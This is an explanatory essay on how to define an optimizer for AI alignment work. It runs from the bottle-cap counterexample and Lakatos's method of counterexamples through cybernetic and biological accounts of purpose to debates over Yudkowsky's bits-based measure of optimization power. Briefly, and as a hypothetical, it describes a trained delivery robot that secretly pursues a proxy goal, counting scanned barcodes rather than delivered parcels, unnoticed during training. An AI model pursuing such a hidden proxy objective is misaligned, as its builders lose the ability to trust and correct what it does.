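# Defining Optimization and the Bottle-Cap Counterexample

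## What a definition of optimization has to decide

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders intend, an optimizer is roughly a system that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Researchers have not agreed on a definition that settles which systems qualify, and they test proposed definitions on cases such as a bottle cap. A cap keeps the water in a bottle. Without it, the water would eventually evaporate or someone would knock the bottle over. Yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer, so a definition has to identify what an optimizer has that the cap lacks.

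The bottle cap is confusing partly because optimization produced it. Designers tried out threads and materials and kept the ones that sealed well, so the cap is *optimized*, meaning that people selected it because it scores well. An *optimizing* thing itself steers towards a high score. The effects of the two can look identical from outside, since the water stays in the bottle either way.

### Scores, rankings and bits

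A traveller wants to reach another city quickly. Ten trains run that day and two are full, so her *feasible set*, the options open to her, has eight members. An *objective function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, where higher is better. Hers could be minus the journey time in minutes, so a 95-minute train scores −95 and a 170-minute train scores −170. To optimize, in the textbook sense, is to find the member of the feasible set with the highest score.

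A *preference ordering* carries less information than an objective function because it ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring the differences between them. If the three fastest trains take 95, 96 and 140 minutes, the objective function shows that the first two are nearly equally good and the third is far behind, while the ordering shows only first, second and third. Every objective function yields an ordering, but many different functions yield the same one. For example, minus the minutes and minus the square of the minutes rank the trains identically. A definition of optimization that needs only an ordering therefore assumes less about a system, but it cannot use how much better one outcome is than another.

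One way to measure how much the traveller achieved by choosing well is to calculate how likely a random choice was to do at least as well, and to express that probability in *bits*, which are base-2 logarithms. If she had picked one of the eight trains at random, she would have had one chance in 8 of getting the fastest. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, that result is worth 3 bits. Getting one of the two fastest (one chance in 4) is worth 2 bits, and one of the four fastest 1 bit. In general, a result that a random choice would match or beat with probability *p* is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so 10 bits is one chance in 1,024. Bits from independent results add up, so two results of one chance in 8 have a joint probability of one in 64, which is 6 bits. We can calculate bits from a ranking of the trains alone, without knowing how much better one is than another.

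### Whether, how much, and what for

Arguments about optimizers often confuse three questions: whether a system is an optimizer, how much optimization has occurred, and what the optimization is for. A bottle cap helps separate them. Suppose an open bottle on a crowded kitchen shelf still holds its water at the end of the day one time in eight, and a capped bottle almost always does. A full bottle in the evening is then a 3-bit result, whether a cap kept the water in or a person stood by the shelf all day and caught the bottle whenever it tipped. The amount of optimization is the same in both cases, but only the person is plausibly an optimizer.

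The objective of the optimization is just as unclear. The cap keeps water in, but it also keeps flies out, and a full bottle in the evening does not show which of these is the objective. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, describes the extreme case on its wiki page *Defining optimization*, where someone can claim that whatever a system does is exactly what it was optimizing for. By that reasoning, a stone in a field is perfectly optimizing for lying in that field. Dovetail does not think this seriously threatens a definition, but it expects a good definition to resolve the problem.

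Alignment researchers care most about whether a system is optimizing, because of how people now build AI systems. Suppose an engineer trains a controller, a program that takes in observations and returns actions. The training process is an optimizer that tries many controllers and keeps those that score well, so the finished controller is optimized in the same sense as the bottle cap. It may or may not also be optimizing. If it is, its objective may differ from the engineer's. For example, a delivery robot scored in training on parcels delivered might instead be optimizing for barcodes scanned at the door, and nobody would see the difference as long as every scan in training came with a delivery. The engineer would like to know this before she switches the robot on, ideally by inspecting the program. She needs more than a definition to do that. *Defining optimization* points out that a formal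 definition could settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving people a practical way to find out.

### False positives, false negatives and replies to them

A definition sorts cases, and a counterexample is a case it sorts wrongly. Under one natural candidate definition, a system optimizes an objective if the objective scores much higher than it would without the system. By that standard, the cap optimizes for water in the bottle, which makes it a *false positive*, a case the definition wrongly includes.

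A *false negative* is a case that a definition wrongly leaves out. For example, a chess program might search thousands of continuations for a win before every move but only ever meet opponents strong enough to beat it. Replacing it with a program that moves at random would not change the results, because both would lose every game. The candidate definition therefore leaves out a system that is plainly trying to win, in whatever sense a chess program tries. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. Requiring a much bigger improvement would exclude some bottle caps, but it would also exclude more weak chess programs.

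Someone who likes the definition can answer a counterexample by accepting that the case is an optimizer and the intuition against it was wrong, by excluding the case, or by revising the definition. Dovetail's researchers "tend to bite this bullet" for very simple systems that settle into one state, such as a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. They count these systems as optimizers, but add that agents are the more interesting class. They are less willing to accept the bottle cap, which they list among the difficult cases. The cap is a tiny change to the bottle that drastically narrows where the water can go, yet they would not normally call it an optimizer. It is not obvious why only the marble should count as one.

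### Euler's formula and the picture frame

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied these replies in mathematics, where the drawbacks of each are easier to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that mathematical concepts start out vague and open-ended and become sharper through long argument, largely through counterexamples. The concept of an "optimizer" is now going through much the same process.

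*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is set in an invented classroom, where a teacher and pupils argue about a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It treats the solid as hollow and made of thin rubber, so that once one face is cut out, the rest can be stretched flat on the blackboard. Diagonals are drawn until every region is a triangle, which leaves V − E + F unchanged because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The triangles are then removed one by one, in an order that keeps the total fixed, until a single triangle is left, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face that was cut out makes the total 2.

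Then a pupil brings up a picture frame. A frame with mitred joints has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces (four each on the front, back, inside and outside), and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

A pupil whom Lakatos names Delta replies that the frame is not a polyhedron. Delta now says that for a genuine polyhedron, every point in space lies on at least one plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon, but every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two separate polygons. The teacher calls Delta's move *monster-barring*, which means saving a claim by redefining its terms to exclude an awkward case. Nothing in the method limits how far the redefining can go. Another pupil asks sarcastically why Delta does not just define a polyhedron as a thing for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute and empty the formula of content. Lakatos notes that the mathematician R. Baltzer had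 suggested that very definition in 1860. E. de Jonquières devised Delta's definition to exclude the frame, but according to Lakatos it also excludes some dented solids that have no hole, so it creates false negatives.

The pupils try other replies. One is *surrender*, which scraps the formula because a single counterexample refutes it. Another is *exception-barring*, which keeps the formula but restricts it, either by listing exceptions such as cavities and tunnels or by retreating to a domain that looks safe, such as convex solids. The teacher objects that nobody can know the list is complete, and that the safe domain probably leaves out many well-behaved solids. *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979) gives an example of that loss from another branch of mathematics. Cauchy had claimed that a convergent sequence of continuous functions always has a continuous limit, and counterexamples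 turned up. Niels Henrik Abel responded by confining such theorems to functions that can be expanded as power series, and so gave up many functions for which the theorem holds. Philipp Seidel instead went back to Cauchy's proof and found the unstated condition it depended on, now known as uniform convergence.

Another method, *monster-adjustment*, redescribes the case until it fits. Vertices minus edges plus faces equals −6 for a star-shaped solid with 12 five-pointed faces, 30 edges and 12 vertices. Counting the visible triangles as the faces instead gives 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, for a total of 2.

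The teacher's method is *lemma-incorporation*, a lemma being an intermediate step in a proof. Lakatos has the teacher accept the frame as a polyhedron and as a refutation, and then ask which step of the proof it breaks. It breaks the first step, because a frame with one face cut out will not stretch flat. If you inflated the whole frame, it would become a ring rather than a ball. So the teacher writes that step into the claim as a condition: V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that can stretch flat after losing a face. The same condition excludes cases that prompted other redefinitions, such as a cube floating inside a larger cube, where V − E + F = 4. A condition found by identifying the failed step usually covers more counterexamples than a patch made to exclude one.

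The repaired proof still fails for a small cube sitting on top of a larger one. This solid does stretch flat, but its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The diagonal step fails because the large cube's top face has become a ring, and one diagonal across a ring does not cut it in two. The teacher adds a second condition, that a diagonal must always divide a face. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that "Eulerian" began as only a label for solids that obey the formula but came to name a worthwhile class, the solids that can be deformed into a sphere.

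These moves carry over to a definition of optimization that lets the cap in.

| Reply | Applied to Euler's formula | Applied to the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Scrap the formula | Scrap the definition |
| Monster-barring | Redefine "polyhedron" so that the frame is not one | Declare that rigid objects are not systems |
| Exception-barring | Claim the formula for convex solids only | Claim the definition for computer programs only |
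| Monster-adjustment | Recount the star's faces as triangles | Count the cap and its designer as one system, which does optimize |
| Lemma-incorporation | Require that the solid stretches flat after losing a face | Find out what the cap fails to do, and require that |

The match is imperfect because the table has no row for accepting the verdict. People do change their minds about what to call an optimizer, but they can't decide that the frame's total is 2.

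Not every odd case is worth diagnosing. Currie complains that Lakatos gives no way to tell a fruitful stretching of a concept from a merely annoying one. Someone could insist on treating continuous functions as polyhedra and demand to know how many faces they have. Currie suggests that the interesting cases are those that lead to new conjectures, but he finds this answer hardly satisfactory. For optimizers, the purpose of the definition helps somewhat. The engineer wants to be warned about certain controllers, and if the definition included the bottle cap, she would get the same warning about every wall, hinge and paperweight.

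A harder difference is that Euler's formula came with a proof, so the class could find the missing condition by looking for the step that failed. A definition of an optimizer has no proof behind it. The nearest substitute is the reasoning that worried the engineer, that a controller with an objective of its own will find ways to raise its score in situations she never tried. The bottle cap doesn't do this. If someone drills a hole in the side of the bottle, the water runs out with the cap still screwed on tight, whereas the person by the shelf would have put a thumb over the hole. A condition based on that difference would have a reason behind it, unlike a clause about rigid objects. That clause also wouldn't help for long, because the human liver, which is neither rigid nor simple, causes the same problem for the definition.

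## Definitions of purposeful behaviour in cybernetics and biology, 1943 to 1977

The person by the shelf responds when the bottle tips, but the cap does not. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, used much the same difference to define purpose. Wiener and Bigelow had been working on anti-aircraft fire, where a gun has to aim at the place a plane is about to reach. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

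"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) considers only an object's inputs and outputs, and ignores its internal workings. It defines *behaviour* as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy itself and *passive* if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

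"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed at any particular final condition. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is purposeful because seeking the target is part of how it runs.

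The torpedo does this by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the next movement. If it points 10 degrees to the right of a ship and each correction removes half of the error, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5. If the ship turns, the torpedo corrects the new error in the same way. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings from 10 degrees right to 15 degrees left, then to 22.5 degrees right, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback. Because their concept led to a new conjecture, it passes the test that Currie proposed for Lakatos's odd cases.

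They divided purposeful behaviour further by whether it uses feedback and how much it predicts.

| Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A snake strikes at a frog | Purposeful, no feedback | The strike is too fast for signals from the frog to change it |
| An amoeba follows a source | Feedback, no prediction | Nothing suggests that it extrapolates the source's path |
| A cat chases a mouse | Feedback, first-order prediction | The cat heads for where the mouse will be |
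| Someone throws a stone at a moving target | Feedback, second-order prediction | The thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone |

The snake fits awkwardly with the paper's suggestion that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, because the snake gets none once it has started to strike. The suggestion presumably means that the snake needs a signal from the frog to launch the strike, but not to steer it.

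By this classification, neither the bottle cap nor the marble in a bowl is purposeful, because both are passive. The marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim. Requiring an object to supply its own energy therefore excludes two troublesome cases, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives no argument that a purposeful object must do so. The paper concedes that each of its divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature.

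### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also complained that the definitions leave "correlation" undefined. He took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, and almost any process ends with an object in some relationship to another.

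His best-known counterexample is a torpedo tied by a cable to its target, a ship. As the ship reels it in, the cable pulls the torpedo back on course after every disturbance until it hits the ship. Someone who watches only inputs and outputs sees an error shrinking towards a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that a towed torpedo is passive and so cannot be purposeful.

*Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's attack, a reply and his rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. The reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, opens by remarking that Taylor seems to object to nearly everything in the earlier paper. Rosenblueth and Wiener use the example of a car chasing a man to run him down. They argue that whether a human driver or mechanical sensors steer the car makes no significant difference to the analysis of its behaviour.

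They also revised the classification so that passive behaviour could be purposeful, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This weakens their position, because without the energy requirement they need another way to exclude the towed torpedo. A marble in a bowl is also hard to distinguish from a compass needle, since each swings about and settles in one place. In Lakatos's terms the revision is neither monster-barring nor lemma-incorporation, because they accepted awkward cases that they could have excluded.

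In his rejoinder, Taylor argued that purposeful behaviour requires an agent that desires something and believes, perhaps tacitly, that the behaviour will bring it about. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without referring to human purposes, because whatever state the process ends in can be called its goal. Dovetail's stone raises the same worry. Taylor's condition excludes the stone, the compass and the torpedo, but it gives the engineer little help with her controller, because she would have to find out whether a program has desires.

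Taylor also observed that the cyberneticians' idea was more than thirty years old. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). Perry's formula was that circumstances vary, the response varies with them, and the result stays constant.

### Matched causes and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff gave a more exact version of that formula in *Analytical Biology* (1950). A duck may fly past a hunter low, at middle height or high, and the hunter can hold the gun at three matching angles. Of the nine combinations, three end in a hit. With a good hunter only those three occur, because the duck's position a moment earlier determines both where it is now and where the gun points.

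Sommerhoff calls this *directive correlation*. A response is directively correlated with a circumstance, with respect to a goal, if two conditions hold. First, both depend on some earlier state of affairs, and both would have been different if it had been different. Second, each response that could have resulted would lead to the goal in the circumstance arising from the same earlier state, but not in one arising from a different earlier state.

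The definition doesn't require feedback, so it covers both the snake and the cat. The shared cause can also come long before the response. Sommerhoff wanted to describe adaptation in general, including evolutionary adaptation, where the shared cause lies in the environment of an animal's ancestors.

The breadth of directive correlation is a problem because the definition also covers a bottle cap. Suppose a factory makes 28-millimetre caps for 28-millimetre bottle necks because a designer wrote "28" on a drawing. If she had written "30", both the cap and the neck would have been wider, and the water would still have stayed in. A 28-millimetre cap on a 30-millimetre neck would leak. The cap's width is therefore directively correlated with the neck's width, with respect to keeping the water in. The definition describes how well the cap was optimized, but doesn't distinguish being optimized from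 optimizing.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite called the set of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal the *variancy*, and said that behaviour has *plasticity* if the variancy has more than one member. If a pigeon gets home in still air, in a headwind and in a crosswind, but not in a storm, its variancy has three members, counting only these conditions. If it could get home only in still air, its variancy would have one member and its behaviour would have no plasticity.

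Plasticity excludes Dovetail's stone, which goes nowhere, but not a ball in a bowl. A ball released anywhere on the side comes to rest at the lowest point, even if it is blown on or nudged on the way down. A pendulum with a little friction does the same. If plasticity is measured by the number of circumstances in which the end state is reached, the ball may well have more of it than the pigeon. Most philosophers in this debate considered the ball a false positive, since otherwise a goal would be just a stable equilibrium. In 2020, the alignment researcher Alex Flint instead counted a ball in a valley as an optimizing system.

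### Nagel's independence condition

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, tried to exclude the ball without referring to minds. According to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012), his larger aim was to show that biology does not need its own logic of inquiry. A definition that covered both organisms and thermostats would support that view.

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel describes a system that maintains a state, which he calls G. Whether the system is in G depends on several variables. Some changes in one variable would by themselves take the system out of G, but within limits the other variables change in ways that compensate. Nagel also requires the variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

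A heated room meets this condition. Suppose it loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and G is a temperature of 20 °C. At 5 °C outside, the furnace must supply 1.5 kilowatts. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C and the furnace does not respond, the room eventually cools to 10 °C. A thermostat raises the output to 2.5 kilowatts, and the room returns to 20 °C. The two variables are the outside temperature and the furnace's output. They match because of how the system is organized. No law of physics connects them, so the furnace can still supply 1.5 kilowatts at −5 °C if the thermostat is disconnected.

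Unlike the furnace, a ball in a round bowl has no goal by Nagel's condition. For a 100-gram ball in a bowl with a radius of half a metre, the force pulling it back along the surface is about *mgx*/*R* for small displacements, where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *x* the displacement and *R* the radius. The force is about 0.1 newtons at 5 centimetres from the bottom and about 0.04 newtons at 2 centimetres. Force and displacement cannot fail to match, because the displacement determines the force, so nothing in the ball compensates for a disturbance in the way the furnace does.

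The condition also excludes the bottle cap, which does not adjust to a drilled hole. It is better than a ban on balls and pendulums because it is based on a property that the thermostat has and both the ball and the cap lack. Lakatos's teacher did something similar with the picture frame.

In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, one of his Dewey Lectures, Nagel (1977) again defended plasticity, persistence in the face of disturbances, and independence as criteria for goal-directedness. His main example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. If it falls, water enters the blood from the muscles, and if it rises, the kidneys remove more. The biologist Ernst Mayr had by then proposed a rival definition, on which a process is goal-directed if it owes its direction to a program, such as the one in an organism's DNA. Mayr's definition also excludes the ball, which has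 no program. But inherited programs also control the knee jerk, which hardly anyone would call goal-directed.

The main criticism of the independence condition is that whether a system meets it depends on which variables one chooses and when one compares them. In a working heating system, outside temperature and furnace output are not independent over an hour, because the thermostat's purpose is to link them. The system still meets the condition because Nagel compares the variables at a single moment and the furnace takes time to respond, but it would be odd if having a goal depended on this delay.

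The ball seems to meet the condition if it is described by its position and velocity instead of by displacement and force. Position and velocity are independent at any moment, since a ball 5 centimetres from the bottom can be moving at any speed in either direction. If the ball is pushed to the left, its velocity soon changes to carry it back to the right, so a change in one variable makes up for a disturbance in the other. A defender of the condition can insist that the variables must belong to separate parts of the system, as the outside air and the furnace do. That reply is sensible, but it moves the dispute to how to divide a system into parts, and physics doesn't supply a unique division.

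### Where philosophers of biology stand now

Philosophers of biology have not settled how to define purposeful behaviour, and most of them turned to the related question of what it means for a heart or a wing to have a function. Much of the debate since Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973) has concerned this question. On Wright's view, the function of the heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts are there. A bottle cap also has a function in this sense. Wright's account explains what it means for something to be optimized but leaves open what makes something an optimizer.

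Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) divides theories of goal-directed behaviour into externalist ones, which identify it by its outward form, and internalist ones, which refer to processes inside the system. The biologist Daniel McShea has revived an externalist view. In *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), and with Gunnar Babcock in *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), he argues that something larger than the goal-directed thing guides it from outside. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food can wander off course and recover because the chemical gradient surrounds it wherever it strays. Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) treats persistence and plasticity as measurable matters of degree.

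A graded account can do without Nagel's sharp line between the ball and the thermostat, but it still needs a reason to rank the bacterium above the ball. Like the bacterium, the ball sits inside something larger that guides it back from wherever it strays.

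## Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, 2008 to 2012

A graded account needs a scale to rank the bacterium above the ball. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He described the basic method in *Optimization* (September 2008) and a fuller version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008). The method gives a number of bits, which he called *optimization power*.

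### From a ranking to a number

The recipe needs a preference ordering and a way of saying how large any set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them is enough. Suppose a driver comes home to a street with eight free parking spaces, prefers to be near her door, and takes the second-nearest space. Two of the eight spaces are at least as good as the one she got, a share of one quarter, so she has exerted 2 bits of optimization power, just as a traveller did by catching one of the two fastest trains. In general, for an achieved outcome *x*,

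optimization power of *x* = log₂ (size of the set of all outcomes ÷ size of the set of outcomes at least as good as *x*).

Yudkowsky added the claim that this number measures the power of any optimization process, including natural selection and human minds, relative to that process's preferences.

Ties lower the score. If the driver doesn't care which of the four nearest spaces she gets, all four are as good as the one she took, and the same parking scores only 1 bit. The farthest space scores 0 bits, because all eight are at least as good. Since the score never falls below zero, a driver with strict preferences who picked spaces at random would still average about 1.1 bits.

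If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the measure gives log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the fractions he had in mind are far smaller than that. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements is a car, let alone one as good as a Corolla. He considered the Corolla optimized because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car. He also noted that it is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible.

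### Surprise and entropy

Yudkowsky described the number as how surprised you would be by a result at least this good if you believed that no optimization process was present. Twenty bits is as surprising as twenty heads in a row from a fair coin. A result with a high score is therefore strong evidence that something optimized it. Yudkowsky said audiences often told him that creationists argue the same way, from the improbability of getting a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms. He agreed that this is improbable, but thought the creationists' mistake is to overlook natural selection, which builds up complexity by keeping chance mutations that work.

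He also compared optimization power to entropy, which here means the number of bits you would have to learn to know a system's exact state. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know how it is set, so it holds one bit of entropy. You can force it to "saved", but under the second law of thermodynamics that bit can't disappear. It has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Because you care about the switch and not the photon, entropy has gone down by one bit relative to your preferences, although the physical entropy of the universe has not. Yudkowsky argued that the second law would make optimization impossible if your preferences didn't separate the things you care about from everything else.

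One commenter asked about a mind with the opposite concerns, which would see the same event as a photon-maximizer happening to bump a switch. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't favour either description. It gives an amount only after someone has decided what the optimization is for and supplied an ordering of outcomes.

### When it pays to posit a mind

If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails, the probability of that particular string is one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The result would count as 30 bits of optimization for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky raised this case and asked how anyone could know that no such mind was involved. Dovetail's example of a stone that optimizes perfectly for lying in its field poses the same problem.

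He answered that describing a mind's goals and power should shorten the total description of events, even counting the part about the mind. The string of flips fails this test because saying that a mind wanted it requires spelling out the whole string, which takes 30 bits, the same as reporting the flips. *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) applies the idea to a lottery. The hypothesis that the lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win on 28 October 2008 is so complicated that it should start with a very low probability.

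An observer who doesn't know what a mind wants has to use some of the evidence to infer its preferences and some to infer its power. These inferences must then make the rest of the evidence easier to predict, by enough to make up for the evidence used. Hanson worried that unless the range of possible preferences is narrow enough, people could explain any behaviour as optimizing something, though he found it interesting that this causes little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and that things of the same kind, such as human beings, often want similar things. An observer can therefore state a preference once and use it for many predictions.

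If all 30 flips land heads, "The coin wants to land heads" covers every flip in one short sentence, so it passes the description-length test. Yudkowsky therefore added a second condition, that no better description should make talk of optimization unnecessary. "The coin always lands heads" predicts just as much without mentioning wants, so there is no reason to treat the coin as an optimizer. The condition excludes the stone for the same reason.

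The condition doesn't exclude Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even though "Deep Blue always wins" is as short as the sentence about the coin. Countless final positions are wins for Deep Blue, and its opponent can push the game towards any of a vast number of others. According to Yudkowsky, describing a system as an optimizer is better than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb it so much that we can't predict its intermediate steps, yet can still predict a narrow final outcome. We can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. With a billiards shot, we normally have to work through the collisions to find out where the balls will stop. Yudkowsky's condition is close to Braithwaite's plasticity, in which a system reaches its goal from varied circumstances, but it also depends on what the observer can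 predict.

Yudkowsky called the condition "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". He argued that a mind that could follow the mechanics of human brains might not need to talk about what people want. He offered both conditions as tests for when to take the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. On this view, calling Deep Blue an optimizer is partly a claim about what its opponents know.

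A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a hard case from physics. According to the principle of least action, a moving body takes the path for which a quantity called the action is smallest (strictly speaking, stationary). The commenter couldn't predict how several bodies would move under one another's gravity, but always found afterwards that the real paths had less action than any the commenter could have proposed. Kasparov's best moves are surprising in the same way. The second condition gives a reason not to conclude that the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent, since Newton's laws predict the same paths without reference to a minimum. But someone who could work through Deep Blue's code by hand could likewise predict its moves without reference to a goal.

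The engineer has her controller's whole program in front of her. If whether it is an optimizer depends on whether she can predict it without mentioning goals, a better debugging tool could turn it into a non-optimizer without changing the program. Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization* that calling an AI "mechanical" is no comfort if its actions wipe out humanity. The danger he describes doesn't depend on an observer. It seems best to read his conditions as advice about when it is useful to talk about goals, which leaves open whether a system has goals when nobody needs to predict it.

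### Effort and easy problems

Most objections in 2008 were to the number itself. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, complained that it didn't account for how many trials, how much time or what resources a process used. Without them, he said, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries everything and is bound to find the top outcome. Yudkowsky responded by treating effort separately. He kept optimization power for what a process achieves and defined *intelligence* as efficient optimization, which he suggested measuring by dividing the bits by the resources used. He could then call evolution powerful but stupid.

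In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky admitted that dividing optimization power by resources was "handwaving". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. A random search needs about 2⁴⁰ tries, or roughly a trillion, to reach a 40-bit result, so if each try took one operation, the first mind would be doing no better than guessing. Reaching 80 bits by guessing would take about 10²⁴ tries, far more than the second mind's two trillion operations. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one mind above another only if it does better with the same resources.

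When MinibearRex (2012) reposted *Measuring Optimization Power* for a new round of discussion, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure should be a rate, in bits per second. He then objected to his own suggestion because a rate is proportional to clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a more damaging objection. He pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to zero, where enlarging the space adds as many bits as you like without making the task harder. The same is true of the ball in the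 bowl. A ball that settles within a millimetre of the bottom scores more bits in a wide bowl than in a narrow one, although it does nothing different.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared two tasks with an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output must be a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so a success counts as fewer bits, even though the second task is very hard and a few lines of code can do the first.

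Yudkowsky replied that Ord found the first task easy because he could see a short program for it, and had invented that program in his head without noticing the effort. A searcher that could only submit strings at random, and learn whether each one passed, would find the first task harder than the second. He said human judgements of how impressive a solution is have to be built on the simpler notion of optimization power. Another commenter answered that the first task would no longer be harder if the tester gave graded feedback, because a searcher that could see whether its strings were getting better or worse would solve it much more easily than the second.

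In the same dispute, another commenter had argued that an optimizer that can climb only a single hill is weaker than one that finds the highest peak among many, even if both end up at equally improbable points. Yudkowsky replied that programmers had recently produced a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. By the commenter's argument, he said, checkers would require no optimization power, since a computer can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He thought this consequence absurd, but some readers took it as his own view. He explained later in the thread that he considered the checkers program an optimization process, the most powerful one possible for that game, and that whether it was deterministic was irrelevant.

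He made a similar point about chess. Deep Blue's programmers spent a fixed amount of effort building it, after which they could win any number of games by pressing a button. Kasparov should therefore be compared with Deep Blue, not with its programmers. The distinction between an optimized thing and an optimizing one applies here, because the programmers optimized Deep Blue, which then did its own optimizing during each game.

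Legg wasn't persuaded. Yudkowsky had introduced the bits to quantify the power of a mind, but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being anything like a powerful mind. Legg seems right about this. The bits measure how rare a result is, and they are little evidence about the process behind it unless we know something about how hard such results are to reach.

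### Wealth, luck and the baseline

Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and political power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then steer the world better than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that raw bits in a single domain are not intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". When a reader of the September post objected that amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent, Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that if he could still get what he wanted without them, he must be very intelligent.

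A commenter also raised a statistical objection to reading the number as surprise. The recipe uses the probability of getting a result *at least* this good without an optimizer. To judge whether an optimizer was present, the commenter argued, you should instead use the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the actual result with an optimizer to its probability without one. If you know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only one time in 1,024. Similarly, on the street with eight spaces, if the driver always gets the nearest space, then a car in the second-nearest earns 2 bits but cannot be hers. The commenter added that the two approaches agree if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, but that this assumption needs stating.

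Assigning sizes to sets of outcomes is also difficult, because real outcomes are rarely a short list of equally likely possibilities. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* asked Yudkowsky how he would assign them. His base case was simple random selection, but he also allowed other choices. In reply to Legg, he compared the problem to looking for lost keys. People search the most likely places first, as if those places had the largest share of the probability. A solution found early in such a search seems obvious, so it earns few bits.

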